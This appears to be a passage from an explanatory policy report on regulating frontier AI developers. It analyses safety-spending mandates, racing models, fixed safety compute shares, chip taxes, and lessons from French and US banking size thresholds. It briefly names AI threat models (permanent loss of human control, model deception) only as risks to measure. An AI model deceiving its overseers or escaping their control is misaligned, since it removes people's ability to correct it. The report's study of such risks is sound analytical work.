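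Companies might also try to split their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already treat related companies as one, and that such attempts would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Outsiders can do some checking with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which presents estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use, but they still have few reliable figures for individual training runs.

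A law can combine these triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a sensible intermediate step, that training one model above 10^26 could bring a whole company under the law, perhaps together with a spending test. SB 53 already works partly this way, but its second test is revenue. Replacing revenue with AI research spending would cover well-funded start-ups with few customers, which currently escape California's heavier duties. It would still miss companies that trail the frontier by a year on small budgets, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for those.

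## Economic models of mandated safety effort and fixed safety shares

A flat safety requirement adds little for the largest developers, which would probably do more than it requires anyway. A requirement that a developer writes for itself adds little until the developer wants to go back on it. Requiring developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety could add far more, but it would need much heavier penalties than SB 53's fines and a way to tell safety work from ordinary engineering.

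### What a legal minimum adds

Let C be a developer's yearly spending on AI development, s* the safety effort it would choose without a law, and m the legal minimum. Both s* and m can change with C. The law binds when m is above s*, and a developer that obeys it then adds m − s* of safety effort.

Suppose a developer with a budget of $1 billion would choose $50 million of safety effort, and that this figure doubles whenever the budget quadruples (an elasticity of one half). The table compares three minimums: a flat $30 million, 80 percent of the developer's planned effort (set by each developer in its own framework), and 5 percent of the budget.

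| Budget (C) | Chosen effort (s*) | Added by flat $30 million | Added by own framework | Added by 5 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $25 million | $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 million | $50 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $4,000 million | $100 million | 0 | 0 | $100 million |
| $16,000 million | $200 million | 0 | 0 | $600 million |

The flat minimum raises safety effort only for developers with budgets below $360 million, so effort rises less steeply with scale. As a developer's budget goes from $90 million to $1 billion, its safety effort rises from $15 million to $50 million without the law, but only from $30 million to $50 million with it.

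The framework rule adds no safety spending at first, because a developer has little reason to promise more than it plans to do, but it can add some later. Suppose the developer with a $4 billion budget plans $100 million of safety work and promises $80 million. A rival then releases a better model, and managers want to cut safety work to $60 million. The promise keeps spending $20 million above what they want, at least until the developer rewrites its framework. California allows this if the developer publishes a justification. Real frameworks promise measures such as tests and safeguards, not dollar amounts, but the same reasoning applies. Making the promise enforceable may also raise s* a little, since customers have more reason to reward a promise that a court can uphold.

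In this example, the 5 percent share adds the most for the largest developers only because chosen effort grows more slowly than the budget. If it grew faster, the same rule would constrain small developers but not the largest ones. Anyone who proposes a fixed share to restrain the biggest companies therefore assumes that those companies' safety share falls as they grow.

### How much a fine can achieve

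The analysis so far assumes that the developer obeys the law. If fines are the only penalty, a developer that cares only about profit would obey only when the net cost of doing so is no more than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The net cost is usually somewhat less than the extra safety spending, because some of the safety work also benefits the developer, for instance by preventing an expensive failure.

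SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below the $100 million or $600 million in the table, even if the company were certain to pay it, and is closer to the estimated cost of the paperwork. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover comes to $900 million for a company earning $30 billion. The expected fine would exceed $100 million of extra spending only if the chance of paying the maximum were above one in nine, and $600 million only if it were above two in three. A chance above two in three seems unlikely, because the regulator must first discover the shortfall and then prove that the team was not "adequate".

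Besides paying fines, a developer that breaks the law may lose customers and its best researchers. Losing access to a market could cost it even more. If our company earned a fifth of its $30 billion annual revenue in the EU, each month out of that market would cost it $500 million in sales. Belfield suggests letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply with safety rules. This is a stronger threat because a frontier developer can't train its next model without chips.

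These threats work best against failures that outsiders can see. A company may well get bad publicity for releasing a model without its promised safety report, but probably not for giving its testers half the compute they need, unless an employee speaks up.

### Why developers may choose too little

The case for a binding minimum depends on s* being too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual economic reason: companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, because much of the harm falls on other people. Competition weakens that incentive further, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

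*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these pressures into impatience for future profits, danger that falls on others, and the contest to be first. A rule that binds every competitor weakens only the contest. Each company would still be impatient and would still ignore much of the harm to everyone else.

Experimental evidence on who neglects safety is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development, and that choices also depended on the opponent's behaviour and how the first round went. These patterns come from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered. The race was also short, and unsafe choices endangered only the person who made them. Still, the result fits the worry that a safety minimum matters most for companies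 trying to catch up.

### When a common minimum helps

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same industry resources are split among more companies, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

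In this model, if there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from the technology's arrival. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it takes part, so it may as well join and hope to win. A company that can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The authors argue that this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

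If that is right, the simple formula m − s* underestimates the effect of a common minimum. Suppose a leading developer spends $100 million on safety and would like to spend $150 million, but fears losing ground to a rival that spends $10 million. The leader already spends more than a $30 million minimum would require, but the minimum may slow the rival enough to make the leader willing to spend $110 million.

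In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out more precisely when companies need such a rule. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate that neither controls. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Companies can "race" at full speed or "pace" by advancing no faster than safety research does.

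The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the gains from racing:

- If the danger is smaller than the extra profit growth the companies get when both race, only racing is stable. Either company would gain by abandoning an agreement to pace.
- If the danger is larger than that, but smaller than the extra growth one company gets by racing while the other's progress stays the same, both outcomes are stable. The companies may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.
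- If the danger is larger still, a company gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

A common rule is most clearly useful in the middle case. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company that races against a racing rival earns 0.345, measured against its current profit. A leader that slows down, or "paces", while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, so it doesn't slow down. By their formula, two equally advanced companies that both pace would earn 0.40 each, 16 percent more than by racing, but neither can earn this unless the other paces too. A law that made both pace would cost them nothing overall, and they would have good reason to support it.

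Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own lost profits, so the low-danger case is more troubling than it sounds. A danger can be small by that measure and still be far too large for the public. The companies would then resist a rule that made them slow down, even though this is when the public would most need one.

The two companies in this model spend nothing on safety and choose only their speed, so the result supports a limit on pace more directly than a minimum safety budget. Budgets could help indirectly, since faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Transparency could also help, because a company that can hide a new model for six months can race unnoticed, and its rival will respond too late. If safety advances at half of full speed, those six months give the company a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Stationing outside evaluators inside the companies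 would shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh show that a shorter delay makes pacing sustainable in more situations. By the same reasoning, requiring companies to tell officials about internal models could do more for safety than the small cost suggests.

### When a minimum displaces effort or fails

A minimum can also lower s*. Suppose three developers spend $100 million, $60 million and $10 million on safety, and a law requires each to spend at least $30 million. If nothing else changes, the third developer spends $20 million more. But the first developer may have spent so much partly to earn a reputation for being careful. If customers now treat every compliant developer as safe enough, it might cut back to $70 million, and the total would fall from $170 million to $160 million.

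Whether that makes the world less safe depends on who can cause a disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider two cases. If every developer can cause one, raising the most careless developer's safety spending from $10 million to $30 million could easily be worth a cut by the leading developer. If only the winner of the race can, and the leading developer is likely to win, its cut matters more.

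A minimum may fail altogether when it doesn't cover important competitors. Jensen and colleagues note that governments have an incentive to regulate too little so that their own companies can beat foreign ones. They also find that where better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a closer race encourages competitors to cut corners. A rule that slowed the leader but not its pursuers could make the race closer. This hardly matters for a rule that requires a few million dollars of spending, but it might for one that took a third of the leader's research budget.

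Jensen and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Han and co-authors in which a government taxes unsafe development or subsidises safe development. Both policies can reduce risk, but only the tax can suppress innovation by more than the extra safety is worth. This can happen when a penalty falls on every risky choice, including those whose benefits justify the risk. The possibility is a weak argument against SB 53, because its fines are too small to deter a frontier developer from anything it badly wants to do.

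### Proposals for a fixed share

Several proposals would directly make safety effort rise with scale. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For a developer with a $4 billion research budget, that would be at least about $1.3 billion. The abandoned EU target of 10 percent of research hours was more modest.

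In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Unlike a fixed share, this amount would not grow with the company's total compute. If the total later quadrupled, the pledge would come to only 5 percent of it.

The most detailed proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. It suggests that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The group would bring in these minimums by the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median estimates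 for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, the group recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

The minimum safety share raises safety effort, while the minimum customer share mainly restricts capability research and still lets the company earn money. A customer share of 100 percent would amount to a pause. The AI Futures Project would have outside auditors, with access much like an employee's, check the shares. It would also forbid companies to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others, since both would turn customer compute back into capability research.

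The group itself has doubts about constant percentages because they slow development most at low levels of capability, when there is less danger and less to gain from extra time. It would prefer a limit on risk, perhaps 1 percent per month. But it admits that this would depend on the judgement of outside assessors, that companies would press them for favourable answers, and that a government could use them to punish companies it disliked.

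### Whether a fixed share keeps up with danger

Jensen and colleagues' model shows what has to be true for a fixed share to be enough. In simplified form, they assume:

performance = B × (capability compute)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are constants. α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

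Suppose α and β are both one half, and a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. The developer then doubles its compute for both purposes, which keeps the safety share constant. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall to about 6.4 to 1, or an 86 percent chance. If θ is one half, they rise to about 10.7 to 1, or a 91 percent chance.

To hold the odds steady, safety compute must grow with an elasticity of θβ/α with respect to capability compute. A fixed share is exactly right only if this elasticity is one. In the example, the elasticity is 2 when θ is 2, so the developer must quadruple its safety compute each time it doubles its capability compute, and any fixed percentage eventually becomes too small.

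Nobody knows the real value of θβ/α for severe risks. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. Those models were far weaker than today's, and refusing harmful requests is very different from staying under human control. Proposals for safety shares of a third, a quarter or a tenth are therefore judgements about what would be prudent and politically possible, rather than figures derived from measurements of danger.

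### Taxing chips

A tax on AI chips would also raise money in proportion to scale. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk by asking whether such a tax should fund safety research. At 2 percent, a developer that bought $4 billion of chips would pay $80 million, and one that bought $16 billion would pay $320 million. The government would need to track only chip purchases, and developers could not lower their tax by reclassifying engineers as safety researchers.

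But the money would leave the company. A public institute could spend it on research that every developer can use, but couldn't secure a particular company's models or delay a release. Some developers might also cut their own safety research, reasoning that they had already paid for it.

A tax also makes compute more expensive, which could improve or worsen safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, identical developers respond to higher prices by buying less compute for both capability and safety. Safety improves if and only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that performance grows faster than safety as everything scales up. Otherwise the tax makes disaster more likely, unless the research it funds offsets the effect. They checked this result numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove it in general. The effects are also mixed in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where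 giving every company more resources speeds up development but makes the outcome safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. A chip tax would have the opposite effects, so it looks better in an industry with many companies than in one with two or three leaders.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a different fee. An intermediary would help laboratories share compute and data, and charge them enough to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that sharing allows. In principle, this ties the fee to danger instead of to chips, but someone would have to estimate the extra risk in money, which is much harder than counting chips.

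### Gan's model of safety compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where the compute for a larger safety share should come from and when a laboratory should use it. Gan's model covers the period between the Automated Coder milestone and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, during which the laboratory's compute doubles every six months.

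In the reference case, the laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Gan assumes these shares and holds them constant as compute grows, so the 5 percent share supports twice as much safety work after six months as at the start.

Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the danger from then on. In the reference case, half of the learning comes from studying the models the laboratory has in use and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

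In the model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up with each month spent at a given capability level, and part comes with each step to a higher level. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each step, but it also adds months of exposure. If research proceeds at full speed, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 75 percent.

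A regulator then moves compute into safety, but may not reduce the value of customers' services during the period by more than 11.5 percent. Because that value rises with the square root of compute, customers' compute can fall by about 22 percent, from 45 percent of the total to about 35. The safety share can then rise from 5 to 14.77 percent, with capability research left at 50. Under Gan's learning formula, almost tripling safety compute makes learning about 36 percent faster.

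The regulator can do better with the same budget by spending more of it early, because knowledge gained early reduces danger for the rest of the period and compute is worth more to customers later, when models are better. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. In both cases, the hazard rate added up over the period roughly halves. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point at this budget.

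These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from an illustrative example that the AI Futures Project stressed was very uncertain. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40 percent, a figure also from that example. Because of this choice, the model was bound to show that safety research works well. If safety research were much less productive, the same 14.77 percent would reduce the probability by much less.

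The model is more useful for comparing policies, such as whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research also delays the point at which it finishes and frees its chips for customers. If customers would then receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute, it is better in the model to take the safety compute from customers now. If they would receive less, capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute. Gan cites one laboratory whose 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. For that laboratory, the model supports taking compute from capability research, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

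Front-loading also casts doubt on the idea that safety's share should rise with scale. In Gan's baseline, safety compute should fall relative to customer compute as the laboratory grows, even if it keeps rising in absolute terms. In some earlier economic models, including one by Jones, society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer. The results differ partly because the danger in Gan's model ends after 18 months at full speed, so late safety work has little benefit. If the most capable systems remain dangerous for decades, a falling share looks much harder to justify.

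Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and can enforce the division, and that the laboratory has no aims of its own, so in effect there is no s*. The laboratory simply carries out the regulator's choice of 14.77 percent. A real laboratory that preferred 5 percent would look for ways to appear to comply without actually doing so.

### Relabelling capability work as safety work

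The easiest way for a developer to meet a fixed safety share is to change what it counts as safety. Suppose a 5 percent rule requires $200 million from a developer that does $100 million of safety work. The developer relabels $60 million of existing engineering that could plausibly count as safety work and spends only $40 million more. Its reported safety spending doubles, but its real spending rises by 40 percent. If it could relabel $100 million, it could comply without any real increase.

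A developer could honestly count research that also improves capabilities towards a safety minimum. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something dangerous, but also makes it a better product. A technique for spotting a model's errors can catch deception and supply better training data. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and expects regulators to struggle because the company knows much more about the research than they do. At worst, a safety minimum would fund research that makes models more dangerous.

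Relabelling also weakens one of Gan's more encouraging results. In the cases Gan tests, a regulator loses little by having to fix the safety share before knowing how well safety research works, but only if safety work doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the regulator can't be sure how much a given share will cost or achieve.

The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. Auditors would then mostly have to check whether the code and results were public, which is much easier than deciding whether they counted as safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. The group would start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to do no great harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the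 system worked.

Publication also has drawbacks. Companies would avoid using their real production code in safety experiments, since it would leak, and the experiments might then reveal less about the models people use. Some results, such as detailed tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, would be dangerous to publish. The group would let auditors approve exceptions, but each exception requires the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. The group considers a safety minimum without publication a competitive alternative. Auditors would then verify that the work was safety research, estimate how much it helped the company's capabilities and adjust the minimum accordingly.

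Regulators could also rely more on a minimum share of compute for serving customers, which is easier to verify than a minimum share for safety. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one. However, a minimum share for serving customers restrains capability research without producing any safety research.

A law could require insurance instead of setting a safety share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies should have to insure against catastrophic risks, because insurers would then insist on minimum safety measures. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has no reason to be satisfied when a company merely relabels engineers as safety staff, and has some reason to require more safety measures as AI models become more dangerous. But it would have to price events that have never happened.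 It would also care only about losses up to its policy limit, and the disasters in these economic models would cause losses far larger than any insurer could pay.

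## Evidence from size thresholds in other laws

Nobody has run a controlled experiment on the AI laws, but economists have studied older laws whose duties start at a set company size. Companies in France and the United States cluster just below these thresholds, though many of the French ones seem to have understated their size rather than stayed small. Older security laws impose duties similar to SB 53's requirement to write a safety framework and follow it, and companies often neglected those duties until outsiders checked.

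### Fifty employees in France

In the 2000s, a French firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff) and a health and safety committee. It also had to share profits with its workers and report details of its employment contracts to the labour ministry every month, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records to estimate what these rules cost manufacturers.

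In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as firm size rises. The French tax records instead show a spike at 49 employees, a dip from 50 to about 58, and fewer firms than expected from the trend at every size above that. The spike and dip suggest that some firms stay small to avoid the rules. The shortfall among larger firms suggests that those that cross the threshold employ fewer people than they otherwise would. From this shortfall, Garicano and colleagues calculate that the rules add a cost equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Firms just below the threshold are also more likely to stay the same size. In their data, 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52.

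In their main estimate, a firm with n employees bears a yearly cost of 0.023n − 0.94 average salaries. That is about a fifth of a salary at 50 employees, 1.4 salaries at 100 and 22 at 1,000. As a share of payroll, the cost rises from 0.4 percent to 2.2 percent between 50 and 1,000 employees. The Future Society, by contrast, estimated that the cost of complying with the AI Act would fall as a share of investment. One likely reason is that some French duties grew with the firm, such as the works council's minimum budget, which was a percentage of payroll.

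But the estimate depends heavily on how economists model the cost. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* explains the same spike with a one-off cost of about a year's salary and a payroll tax of only 0.04 percent. Over ten years, a firm with 100 employees would pay about 14 annual salaries by the first estimate and 1.4 by the second. Clustering is therefore good evidence that crossing a threshold costs something, but much weaker evidence about whether the cost keeps rising afterwards, which is what matters if the goal is for safety effort to rise with scale.

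### Small on paper

French firms report their own headcount on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, reconstructed each firm's headcount from social security records, which list individual employees and are much harder to manipulate. The spike in the number of firms with 49 employees disappeared when they used these records.

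Near the threshold, the share of firms that declared fewer staff than these records showed rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 exactly two, and so on. Some firms left out more than 20 employees. Ordinary mistakes would not bring the declared total to 49 so often.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that evasion could explain much of their result, because employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and prison. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the tax authorities don't check headcount, because it generally doesn't affect a firm's tax bill. Garicano and colleagues also repeated their analysis with social security data and got similar costs, though the break at 50 was less pronounced. Askenazy and colleagues see no break there. Their evidence of under-reporting is persuasive, but it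 doesn't show that the rules cost firms little. As they acknowledge, firms that hide employees to avoid a rule probably think complying would be costly.

Under-reporting size also seems to have let firms avoid setting up works councils. Among single-site firms, the share with a works council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent when declared size reached 50. The share did not jump at 50 actual full-time equivalents, the measure the law used. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works council election.

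Unions and staff could usually see only the declared headcount. Until 2016, only an auditor appointed by the works council was entitled to check the full records on their behalf, so workers without a works council could not use such a check to prove they were entitled to one. In a profit-sharing dispute that France's highest civil court ruled on in 2017, the employer's auditor counted 49.33 employees for March 2005 and the works council's auditor counted 50.14.

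Firms that declared 49 employees grew about as fast as those that declared 50 or more, which suggests that the threshold did little to hold back real growth. But firms just above the threshold made about €1,100 less profit per employee, or roughly €55,000 per firm. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing. That looks too high, because they put 0.2 percent of a 50-person payroll at €29,000. Garicano and colleagues use an average wage of about €32,000, which would make that figure €3,200, and the two duties would then explain about €30,000 of the gap. About €20,000 of that is profit sharing, which moves money from owners to staff and isn't simply waste. Neither team measured whether the health and safety committees prevented accidents.

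### Asset thresholds for US banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tied many duties to a bank's total assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* warns that rules based on a single cut-off can create "cliff" effects, in which a little growth triggers a large change in duties.

Banks clustered below the $10 billion threshold, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. At the time, banks that stayed above it for four quarters had to run annual stress tests, which estimate how they would fare in a recession. These tests are the closest banking equivalent to evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities. But a cap on debit card fees started at the same size, cutting affected banks' revenue from those fees by about 52 percent, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*.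 The clustering alone is not enough to separate banks' desire to avoid the tests from their desire to keep the fees.

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds held back their growth, increasing their assets and loans more slowly. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of such thresholds, cites research estimating that crossing the $50 billion threshold adds about $4.16 million a year in compliance costs, or roughly 52 compliance officers. That is less than 0.01 percent of the assets of a bank that size.

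*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimated the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules from how far banks went to stay below the size thresholds. The cost was substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. This is a reason to be careful with AI developers' claims about their compliance costs, especially when they are lobbying against a law.

In 2019, regulators replaced the single category of banks above $50 billion with four categories, each with somewhat heavier duties than the one below. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) found that fewer banks then clustered below $50 billion, but clusters appeared below the new thresholds at $100 billion and $250 billion. Adding further compute thresholds in the EU could have a similar effect, since each would give some developers a reason to stop just short of it.

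### Whether AI developers would stay below a threshold

The French dip ends at about 58 employees, so the rules mostly held back firms that would have been only slightly above the threshold. A developer planning a training run of 1.05×10^26 operations might likewise cut it by 5 percent to stay below 10^26, losing very little capability. A developer planning 5×10^26 would have to cut its run by 80 percent. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a leading developer that stayed at the threshold for a year would end up using about a fifth as much compute as its rivals. It is very unlikely to do this to save a few million dollars in compliance costs. A developer further behind, with less to gain from a larger model, might well do it.

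A developer near the threshold would find it cheaper to change how it counts compute than to change its model. It could argue over whether discarded runs count, much as the two French auditors argued over fractions of an employee. AI regulators have one advantage over the French authorities, because they could examine every large developer's figures in detail instead of relying on hundreds of thousands of tax returns.

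Outsiders would struggle to detect clustering just below the threshold even if it happened. The French studies had data on many thousands of firms, but outsiders know of only a few models above 10^26, and their compute estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.95×10^26 from 1.05×10^26.

If a regulator with access to exact figures found developers trimming their training runs to stay under the threshold, it would have good evidence that the law was a binding mandate. A French firm that already had a works council and shared its profits had less reason to stop at 49 employees, and a developer that already tests its models and publishes the results has little reason to avoid SB 53. But a lack of trimming wouldn't show that the law isn't binding, because developers that cross the threshold freely may already do what the law requires, or may dislike the duties but gain far more from a larger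 model.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

Management-based regulation, as scholars call it, requires companies to assess their own risks, write a plan and follow it, but lets them decide most of the content. This approach is attractive because companies know their own operations better than officials do. However, it can lead to symbolic compliance, in which a company creates policies, committees and job titles that look like compliance but change little about how it works.

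*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the US research organisation RAND, examined how American regulators and industry bodies get companies to protect dangerous materials and sensitive data. The closest parallel to SB 53 is a programme for chemical plants. A plant that held more than a set quantity of certain chemicals had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan to meet 18 goals, such as preventing theft. Federal officials then reviewed the plan and helped the plant improve it.

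SB 53 requires the plan but not the review, since California cannot demand a stronger framework. Mitch and colleagues consider that review critical because companies with a lot of discretion may otherwise invest too little. The alternative is to prescribe exact measures, which are easier to enforce but can lead companies to comply without thinking about security. For example, requiring a fence makes little sense for a chemistry building on an open university campus, where controlling who enters it would work better.

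The way regulators check compliance seems to matter at least as much as the type of rule.

| Regime | Method of checking | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Mostly self-assessment in the early years | Widespread non-compliance once officials audited a sample; many organisations lacked basic safeguards |
| Defence contractors | Companies vouched for themselves | Audits in 2019 found missing login protections and poorly protected information |
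| Payment cards | Automated scans, among other checks | Some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses could still get certificates |
| Cloud services for government | Authorisation before use | Delays led some agencies to use uncertified services |
| Electricity grid | Voluntary standards, with no power to penalise until 2005 | Some companies did not fully follow the standards |

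The health and defence cases are the strongest evidence against relying on a company's word. In both, many companies lacked safeguards that were specific and well understood. The audits revealed these gaps but didn't show how far regular auditing would close them. The payment card case shows that an outside check can also result in a certificate that means little if the test is poor.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how well companies protect themselves. Their evidence is mostly about whether companies followed the rules, and it can't show how many attacks the rules prevented.

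Oversight also tends to weaken over time. The number of people investigating breaches of health privacy rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. Officials went more than a decade without updating the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the legal authority for the programme overseeing those plants expired in 2023.

### From hospitals and chemical plants to AI developers

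The shortage of inspectors should be much easier to solve for AI. At one point, 60 investigators covered more than a million health organisations, or about one for every 17,000. California's Justice Department expected to need eight staff under an earlier draft of SB 53, probably at least one for every large developer. With so few developers, officials could read every framework closely and visit each one.

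Auditors of AI developers will find it harder to know what to look for. An auditor can see whether a hospital requires a second login step, but no accepted checklist exists for judging whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly enough for deception or loss of control. Mitch and colleagues note that even standards for AI security, a narrower and more familiar subject, are underdeveloped. Without such standards, an auditor may end up just checking whether the documents exist and match each other. Illinois's audits could have this problem when they begin in 2028, though they should still catch a developer that skips tests it promised to run.

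Rules for AI will also go out of date sooner. A chemical plant may look much the same after five years, but a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. This helps only if they update the tests and safeguards as well as the text.

Health regulators can learn from frequent failures, including data breaches, which are listed publicly if they affect more than 500 people. AI catastrophes are too rare to learn from in this way. Suppose a law halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of a decade without one would rise from 82 percent to 90 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the law had worked. Regulators can learn more from less serious incidents and near misses, which are more common, provided that developers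 report them.

The older laws are most useful as a guide to protecting models from theft. Many of the safeguards are the same ones that other industries use. Officials can test them by hiring people to break in, and a developer can't pass a well-designed test of this kind by improving only its written policy.

Mitch and colleagues build such tests into a hypothetical law with duties based on training compute. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10^23 operations would register them, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. Models between 10^23 and 10^26 would require a security plan and yearly audits. For models above 10^26, the plan would have to protect against attacks by foreign states, and government experts would try to break in. The regulator could halt training or release after serious or repeated violations, and fines for the worst failures would start at $10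 million and grow daily.

This would make security effort rise with scale in two steps, and it would specify the required level of protection much more clearly than SB 53 does. But the rules would be the same for every model above 10^26. Beyond that point, effort would rise only because more valuable models attract more determined attackers, which makes the same security goal harder to meet.

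## What developers report spending on safety

Anthropic reports that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. Combined with the company's accounts, this suggests it spent more than 200 times as much on safety compute in six months as The Future Society expected compliance to cost for one very large model. But the 6 percent figure covers only one week at one company, after the EU's and California's duties began, so it can't show whether those laws raised safety effort.

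### Six percent and twelve percent

Anthropic published the figure in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), and how companies divide their compute. The company says it included compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

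Anthropic reported safety's share of its compute for the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Safety took about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development, which covers building models rather than serving customers. It took about 12 percent of the compute used for research driven by AI agents, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains.

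The two percentages overlap, so they can't be added. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for research that week, and agents drove 20 of them. Safety would take 6 units in total, including 2.4 of the agents' 20. The other 3.6 would be 4.5 percent of the remaining 80 units. Large training runs may explain much of the gap, because they use a huge amount of compute and safety research usually needs less.

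### What counts as safety

Infobae gives three examples of what Anthropic counted as safety: alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations. The examples don't include protecting a model from theft or running the filters that block misuse after release. Choices about what to count can double or halve a safety share. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a hypothetical company that uses 4 percent of its compute for filters against misuse and another 4 percent for research that does almost nothing for capabilities. Its safety share is 4 percent or 8 percent, depending on whether the filters count.

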